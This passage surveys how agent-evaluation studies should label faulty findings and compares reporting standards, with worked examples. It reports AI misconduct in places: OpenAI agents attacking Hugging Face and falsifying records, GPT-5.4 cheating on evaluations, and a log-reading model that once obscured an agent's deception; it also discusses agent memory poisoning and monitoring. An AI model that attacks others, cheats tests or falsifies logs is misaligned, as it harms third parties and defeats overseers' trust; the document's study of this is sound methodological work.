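Chen and colleagues end their paper with a scorecard of 87 graded claims. They count 7 as withdrawn or superseded, 11 as failed, 7 as corrections of their own mistakes, 8 as impossible to decide with their data, and 4 as acknowledged limits. They grade most of the other 50 as "measured".

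One scorecard entry covers the researchers' earlier claim that the rate at which a model copies false notes early on predicts how often its memory fills up with them. With three random starting points, the rank correlation was as high as 0.98. With 44, it fell to between 0.31 and 0.80, and none of these values was statistically significant. The entry gives both sets of values and marks the claim as unsupported, so someone who has cited the original figure can see in one line that it no longer holds and why.

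The scorecard is less useful as a quick reference because readers have to look up or guess what statuses such as "split", "vacuous here", "tie" and "diagnosed" mean. The total number of entries is also unclear, because the table notes mention 27 main entries and 63 subordinate ones, which makes 90.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, puts the most important corrections before the abstract. The study concerns a pattern in agents' logs that an earlier version recommended for detecting attacks. In a note at the top, Leong reports reversing this recommendation and lists the other withdrawals. Leong also repeats each correction where it applies in the paper.

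A table then gives each claim a letter for its kind of evidence, such as a test planned in advance or an exploratory analysis. Leong downgraded two claims from planned to exploratory without changing any numbers, because the plans had covered how to collect the data but not this analysis. This is a good reason to record a claim's status separately from its value. The letters mostly describe how Leong obtained the evidence, though, so readers have to read the entry to find out whether a claim still holds.

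In both papers, the authors grade their own claims. A long list of small withdrawals could make the remaining claims look more thoroughly tested than they are, so outside reviewers would still need to check some of the grades against the data.

### Where to put the label

The label should appear beside the number because people copy numbers from tables and charts without reading the appendix. If the full label doesn't fit in a table, the table can show the finding's status and a symbol that refers readers to the rest. The status should also appear inside any chart image, since people share images without their captions.

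The label belongs in the abstract if the abstract states the finding. Tao and Yin's abstract reports that altered results lower success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points, but doesn't mention that some alterations were misplaced. The omission does little harm, because even if all eight affected AutoGen runs had failed instead of succeeding, the 26-point drop for that harness would have grown by only 7 points. If a fault could reverse the headline result, leaving the fault out of the abstract would mislead most readers.

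The label should also appear in the data file, because other researchers may combine the data with their own without opening the paper. The file should flag each affected run, state the cause, and give both the original and corrected values. Tao and Yin store three scores for each of 5,396 logs: one from an earlier scoring program, one from the revised program with the original answer key, and one from the revised program with a corrected key. Comparing the scores shows whether a score changed because of the program or the key.

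Researchers can also generate the tables and the abstract from the data file, so that a correction reaches every copy of a number. When Chen and colleagues began doing this for some of their numbers, they discovered that four of the six programs behind the numbers in their abstract had never saved their results, so the abstract was the only lasting record of them.

### Two public corrections

In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in how the statistical model behind its time horizons used regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

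The second half of that statement matters most for forecasts. Suppose a new model's horizon is eight times that of a model released a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of four months. If the correction lowers only the new model's horizon, by the full 20%, the ratio falls to 6.4 and the doubling time rises to about 4.5 months. Readers of a label that mentioned only "up to 20%" would not learn that the trend had also changed.

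Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected the questions instead of the analysis. Its benchmark FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems, with research-level problems in Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of these flags were right and promised corrected scores after a human review. The new version followed on 12 June:

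| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The numbers of corrected and removed problems come from the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and the totals from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The interim notice had therefore understated the problem, but it warned readers a month before Epoch had replacement scores.

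Epoch gave the corrected benchmark a new version number and kept the old version available. The two versions contain different sets of problems, so a score is ambiguous unless it comes with the version number. For example, a model that solved 30 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems scored 60%. If it solves the same 30 in the new version, and the seven removed problems were all among its failures, it scores 30/43, or about 70%, even though it is no better at mathematics.

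The changelog entry gives the number of problems but not the effect on scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the old scores were too low, but the old ranking is still broadly right. However, the source is a company blog, and Epoch's own comparison of old and new scores would be better evidence.

The two corrections show why a label has to identify the cause of the contamination. METR could apply its fix to existing runs. Epoch could re-score old answers to problems where only the answer key was wrong, but it had to rerun the models on problems where it changed the question.

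### A specimen label

Suppose a study finds that agents ask for permission before deleting files more often with harness A than with harness B. The authors later discover that harness B lost some messages. Their label could look like this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agents asked for permission in 62% of runs with harness A (310 of 500) and 48% with harness B (240 of 500) |
| Affected metric | Share of runs with a recorded request for permission |
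| Cause | From 3 to 9 March, harness B did not log messages that agents sent while a tool was running |
| Affected runs | 120 of 500 with harness B, none with harness A |
| Direction | The rate for B is too low, so the difference is too large |
| Without these runs | 57.9% for B (220 of 380); difference of 4.1 points, 95% interval −2.4 to 10.6 |
| Worst case | 68% for B, if every affected run without a recorded request contained one |
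| Status | Undecided since 2 April |

The abstract could read, "Agents asked more often with harness A (62% against 48%; undecided, because harness B lost some requests)."

The analysis excludes all 120 runs from the affected week, including 20 in which the harness recorded a request. Excluding only the 100 runs without a recorded request would give B a rate of 240/400 = 60%. That would be too high, because the only runs kept from that week would be ones in which the agent asked.

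The finding would be labelled "weakened" if the interval without the affected runs were, say, 2 to 11 points and the worst case still favoured harness A. The authors could settle the question by repeating the 120 runs with a repaired harness.

### Objections to labelling

A label is for a known, systematic fault that could change the conclusion or noticeably change a number that people are likely to quote. Every metric is imperfect, so if researchers labelled every flaw, they would have to label every finding and readers would stop paying attention. Confidence intervals already account for random error, and a detector's ordinary error rate belongs in its provenance record. The change from 0.994 to 0.993 in Chen and colleagues' abstract needs only a correction.

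Authors have some discretion in applying this threshold, and they may decide too readily that a fault is harmless. The data file should therefore record every known fault, including those too small for a label in the text. Other researchers can then repeat the analysis without the affected runs and dispute the finding's status if they disagree.

Many readers will ignore labels, as the citations of retracted papers suggest, and somebody who copies a figure from a news article that left out the label won't see it. But a label takes only a few words, and it helps readers who look at the original table or use the data file. We don't know how much it helps, but researchers could test this by giving two groups the same results, with labels for only one group, and comparing the summaries that each group writes.

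Labels may also punish honest authors, and this worry is harder to answer. Tao and Yin found 204 misplaced alterations because they audited 3,319. A study without an audit would have nothing to label and would look cleaner. If reviewers or readers hold labels against a study, researchers will learn not to look for faults.

Some organisations already treat corrections as a normal part of their work. METR (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" in a progress report, next to its new research. But METR and Epoch AI are well known, and a correction may harm a doctoral student with one paper much more than it harms them.

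Labelling would be fairer if every study had to state what it had checked, whether or not it found any faults. Both "We audited 300 of 5,000 logs and found no faults" and "We did not audit the logs" are useful to readers, and the second should worry them more than a label on a well-examined result. Without such a statement, a missing label could mean either that the metric is sound or that nobody checked it.

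## What do existing reporting standards require, and what do they leave out?

Epidemiologists and AI researchers have written the reporting standards relevant to agent logs. The epidemiological standards are for studies of people and health records, while the AI standards are mainly for tests in which an evaluator chooses the task and scores the result. All of them are voluntary, although some medical journals require submissions to follow the epidemiological ones.

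### Two standards from epidemiology

STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) is a checklist of 22 items that a group of epidemiologists, statisticians and journal editors published in 2007. It covers studies in which researchers observe people without assigning them a treatment. Authors state where, when and how they found their participants, how they measured each variable and how they dealt with missing data. They also give the number of people at each stage, from those who might have been eligible to those in the final analysis, and explain any losses. In the discussion, they consider the direction and size of possible biases.

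These items apply well to agents, but authors first have to define what counts as a participant. On Moltbook, a participant could be an account, an owner or a configured agent. Jiang and Colditz, who used STROBE for their cohort of 200 agents, avoided this problem by creating the agents themselves.

RECORD (2015) adds 13 items to STROBE for studies of routinely collected health data, such as hospital records and insurance claims. Hospitals often assign diagnosis codes for billing, so a search for the diabetes code may miss some people with diabetes and include others without it. RECORD therefore requires authors to list the codes they used to select and classify patients, and to cite or report any validation of those codes. They must also state how much of the database they had access to and how they cleaned the data.

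Logs from ordinary use are similar to the health records that RECORD covers, because neither were recorded for research. A rule that classifies accounts as autonomous by the timing of their posts is like a diagnosis code that classifies patients. RECORD would require Li to publish the rule for the Moltbook accounts and any evidence that it works. He published the rule, but his second draft leaves out most of the evidence that was in the first. RECORD has no items on models, tools or harnesses.

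### Standards for AI evaluations

STREAM is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It requires companies to report the number of test questions, the exact model version, how they created the grading criteria, the number of runs and how uncertain the results are. If a model grades the answers, companies must also report whether they compared its grades with those of people or other models.

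For the items on conclusions, companies state what result would have proved their conclusions wrong, whether they registered this in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. The standard covers only reporting, so a company that runs a poor test can still meet every item by describing it fully.

A benchmark's name is often not enough to identify the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI modified the biology benchmark ProtocolQA, replacing its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The resulting score is not directly comparable with published results for the original version.

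Evaluation Cards are entries in a public database, and software fills in most of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) bases their design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. (The abstract reports 10 interviews, and the main text reports 12.) Each card traces a score to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

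The cards are deliberately permissive, so a half-empty card is still valid. The underlying framework also covers decisions made before and during an evaluation, such as pilot runs, but the cards omit most of these because published sources rarely report them. Without that information, selective reporting is hard to detect.

Two government documents give advice on running automated evaluations. NIST AI 800-2 comes from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026 and hopes that evaluators will adopt the practices voluntarily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on agent reliability.

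The other document, from July 2026, is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network, NAAIMES for short, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its document builds on the NIST draft and addresses independent evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to:

- keep complete logs of both the tested model and any model that acts as judge;
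- record the model version, provider, code version and settings;
- mark each log as a trial run, a development run or a final run;
- compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample;
- record which settings they tried and discarded.

The third item would help with flow counts, since readers often can't tell whether "all runs" includes trial runs. But NAAIMES excludes evaluations of agents from its scope, though it notes that many of the practices apply to them. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how models tend to behave, so it offers little help to someone reporting how often agents deceive users.

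*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is by OpenAI, whose own models undergo such evaluations. It recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing, describe the harness and the budget, and explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks. Unlike most of the other standards, it also covers what to do with confirmed cases. Evaluators should report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much this changes the result. OpenAI's example is METR's handling of cheating by GPT-5.4.

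The playbook also explains why reports should state limits such as the token budget. In a UK AISI test of cybersecurity skills, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that a score measured under such a limit is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sound advice, but some of the playbook's recommendations also suit OpenAI's interests, such as testing its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent.

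The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to an obligation. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But companies can choose whether to sign it, and these three requirements are general goals, not a list of what to publish.

### What a rollout card contains

A rollout card is a package of logs and the information needed to turn them into scores. Masters and colleagues, who work at the company Deepflow and at Nanyang Technological University, designed it for research on agents. It has four parts:

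- the record of each run;
- a list of the reporting rules behind each score;
- a drops manifest for each rule, which lists what the score leaves out;
- a statement of anything the researchers removed or restricted, and why.

The record consists of five lists: events (such as messages and tool calls), tasks with the agent assigned to each, dependencies between tasks, researchers' notes, and changes to the record. A failed run stays in the record with a status that shows the failure, even if the software crashes. Corrections are new entries, so the old value remains visible.

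The drops manifest is the most original part. For a made-up study of 500 runs, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | Success rate, calculated with version 1.2 of the scoring script |
| Data used | Final status and test result |
| Filters | Left out 40 runs that ended in a server error |
| Details merged | Treated a team of agents as one agent |
| Information lost | How long each action took, in what order the agents acted, and which agent made a mistake |

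If 276 runs succeeded, the study would report 276/460 = 60%. A reader with the manifest could calculate that the rate is 276/500 = 55.2% if the 40 lost runs count as failures. The reader would also know that the full record might show whether one agent in the team caused most of the failures, which the score can't show.

Researchers have to describe some of the lost information themselves, and they may overlook something. The card also doesn't prevent them from choosing a flattering metric, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge.

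Reporting rules matter for token use as well as success rates. In one case, two accounting conventions gave 260,421 and 130,213 input tokens for the same request because one counted stored text twice. A study that reports only "tokens used" could therefore make an agent's consumption look twice as high as it was.

Complete records also let other researchers ask new questions. MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, came with success labels and detailed logs, from which Masters and colleagues calculated that failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens and successful ones 11,586. Nobody could have found this pattern from success rates alone, though it doesn't show that longer collaboration causes failure, since harder tasks may take more tokens. Most of the public releases the researchers considered contained only final outputs.

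### How the standards compare

| Standard | Population | Lost runs | Metric provenance | Validation | Breakdown by group | Labelling of contaminated findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROBE | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Data source and method | Partly | Yes, for any groups analysed | Discussion of bias, but no label |
| RECORD (added to STROBE) | Codes used to select cases | Cases filtered out | Full list of codes | Yes | Nothing new | Discussion of misclassification, but no label |
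| Rollout cards | Runs in the package, but not how researchers chose them | Yes | Yes | No | Readers can calculate it | Optional notes |
| Evaluation Cards | Model and benchmark | No specific item | Yes | In the framework | By subset of a benchmark | Automatic warnings about missing settings and conflicting scores |
| STREAM | Model version and number of questions | No | Yes | Yes | Alternative test conditions only | No |
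| NAAIMES (builds on NIST AI 800-2) | Purpose and settings of each run | Records of problems and reruns | Yes | Yes | Separate measures for separate skills | Records of problems, but no label |
| OpenAI playbook | Tested system and tasks | Refusals only | Scoring method and harness | Checks for cheating and faulty tasks | No | Effect of confirmed cases on the score |

The oldest standard is still one of the best for reporting lost runs. The AI standards require much more detail about models and settings, but among them only rollout cards would reliably reveal the kind of missing runs that changed the scores in the calculator experiment. STREAM, for example, requires the number of runs but not the number that crashed.

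The AI standards are also weak on populations because they assume that the evaluator started every run, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A study of deployed agents also needs STROBE and RECORD, since its main problem may be that the logs come from unusual users.

None of the seven requires a visible label beside a contaminated finding. OpenAI's playbook comes closest, but it covers problems evaluators find before publishing. It has no procedure for a fault discovered after others have cited the result.

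The standards also don't require enough information about validation for readers to correct a reported rate for the grader's errors. STREAM requires companies to state whether they compared an automatic grader with people, but a company could meet this item by answering "no". Even if a company published an agreement rate, that alone would not be enough to make the correction.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

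McCaslin and colleagues argue that clinical medicine has benefited from reporting standards such as CONSORT, STROBE's counterpart for randomised trials. The evidence is mixed. A 2012 review by Turner and colleagues for the research network Cochrane compared articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT with articles in journals that didn't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors, which could explain some of the difference.

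In a randomised trial published by Hair and colleagues in 2019, the journal PLOS ONE required a completed checklist, called ARRIVE, for half of the animal studies submitted to it. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, the conditions in which the animals lived, and no article in either group met the whole checklist. Asking authors to complete a checklist evidently does little if nobody compares it with the article.

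Audits of AI evaluations show that reporting is poor, but not whether standards improve it. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score;
- the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields on the card;
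- only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark;
- where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

When developers and outsiders had reported the same result, outsiders provided 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers provided none. Some of these gaps may exist only in the database, because software compiled much of it from leaderboards and web pages and could have missed a setting reported in a paper's appendix. The 51.9% figure covers only the few results that several parties had reported, and those may be unusually popular or disputed.

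The audit of 50 code repositories, none of which showed lost runs beside the score, has the same limitation, since it describes one point in time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports with STREAM, but all three came out before the standard. They could serve as a baseline, but to find out whether STREAM works, researchers would have to score later reports the same way, ideally alongside reports on topics it doesn't cover.

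Reuel and colleagues say that they rely on software because developers have not widely adopted documentation that somebody has to fill in by hand. This saves work, but software can only collect what people have already published, so it misses any crashed run that nobody recorded.

### What can researchers state about private logs?

Private logs don't prevent researchers from publishing counts, error rates and methods. Rollout cards distinguish five kinds of release, which leave outsiders with different possibilities for checking a result:

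| Release | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Full logs | The labels, the scores and any new question about the runs |
| Redacted logs | The same, except where it depends on the removed parts |
| Logs with restricted access | The same, but only for approved researchers |
| Derived data, such as one label per run | The calculation of the scores, but not the labels |
| Description only | Whether the stated method makes sense |

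Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows how much a company can disclose about its customers' runs without releasing them. It reports sample sizes and caveats, so readers can see what each figure counts, but they still have to trust Anthropic's labels.

STREAM tells companies to leave out details that would be dangerous to publish, such as test questions about biological weapons, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Researchers could do the same with confidential logs, for example by having an outsider relabel a random sample and publish the four counts that show how often the instrument was right and wrong.

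OpenAI's playbook is looser because its list of details to report is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It also has no instruction for evaluators to state what they left out, so readers might not be able to tell whether a missing number is secret or was never measured.

### An independent investigation at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, gave outside researchers unusual access to a company's logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its account of the method covers most of what a reader would need to know:

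| Aspect | What the investigators disclosed |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July; almost all the logs date from 7 July or later |
| Agents | Those that used a shared message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched |
| Logs | About 1,300, including the agents' full reasoning |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI over three visits; they could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
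| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but not the scope and terms of the investigation |
| Instrument | OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs, and the investigators checked some of its work |

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 logs that it had found by searching for signs of the attack, so any estimate of how many agents took part based on that sample would have been far too high. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 logs, partly overlapping with the first set. It chose these because the agents had used the message board. This sample is much better for studying the board's users, but it still can't represent all the agents that OpenAI launched.

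OpenAI did not allow METR to publish some of the numbers, but even a vague figure can be useful. If "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, the roughly 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them.

The investigators also checked whether their logs were complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the logs for the action that sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the logs captured a bit over 90% of it because parts of many logs were missing. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If they had found 91 of the messages, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 84% to 95%.

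Agents had falsified some of the records, so a study should state how it checked that its logs are genuine. One way is to compare them with data from another system. The investigators had to reconstruct the times of actions, and they checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Rollout cards instead include a code calculated from each file, and the code changes if anybody alters the file. This can reveal changes made after the researchers stored a log, but it can't show that the log was accurate to begin with.

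### When a model reads the logs

Many of the logs were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not have read them all. They checked what they could of the well over a thousand pages of analysis that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and found serious mistakes. In one case the model left out a large part of the data for a chart, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

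The model used to read the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also running about 5% of the agents in the incident, which creates a further problem. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. They found no sign that it was lying to them but could not rule it out. Using a second model from another developer could have revealed some of these biases, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential logs to a competitor.

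METR handled some of this uncertainty well. When the model could not reliably tell two types of message apart, the investigators merged them in the chart and explained why. Shorter versions of a report can easily omit such disclosures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for Redwood's website, repeats the period, the exclusions and the lack of payment, but doesn't mention the free use of OpenAI's models or that an AI model did most of the reading.

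### Privacy, cost and selective disclosure

Breaking results down by group can expose individual customers. Suppose a company reports 60 failures in 1,000 runs and gives separate results for every industry except one, which has a single customer with four runs. If the published industries add up to 57 failures in 996 runs, anybody can work out that this customer's agent failed in three of its four runs. To protect the customer, the company would have to merge that industry with another or withhold a second industry's results too.

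Removing names from logs may not make them safe to share, since an agent's tool calls can contain file names, code or a customer's business plans. For logs from ordinary use, researchers can often offer only restricted access or derived data. They have less reason to withhold logs when they wrote the tasks themselves and no customer was involved, although they may still want to keep test questions out of training data.

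Storing logs is cheap compared with analysing them. Masters and colleagues' card for 1,980 runs of τ-bench takes up 180 megabytes, and the one for 1,056 runs of MAESTRO 4.3 gigabytes. The investigation at OpenAI cost about $300 per log in model time, including experiments and repeated analyses. A small research group can't afford that, but counting its lost runs and describing how it chose its logs would cost almost nothing. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first.

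Selective disclosure is harder to solve because each published number can be accurate. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company might report dangerous capabilities only for a model with its safeguards on, making the model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. A complete rollout card for those runs wouldn't reveal that the company had also tested the model without safeguards. Readers would need a list of all the tests the company ran, including those whose results it withheld.

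An independent investigator can help, but may also depend on the company's goodwill. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that when it decided on some of the wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can account for this pressure only because METR disclosed it.
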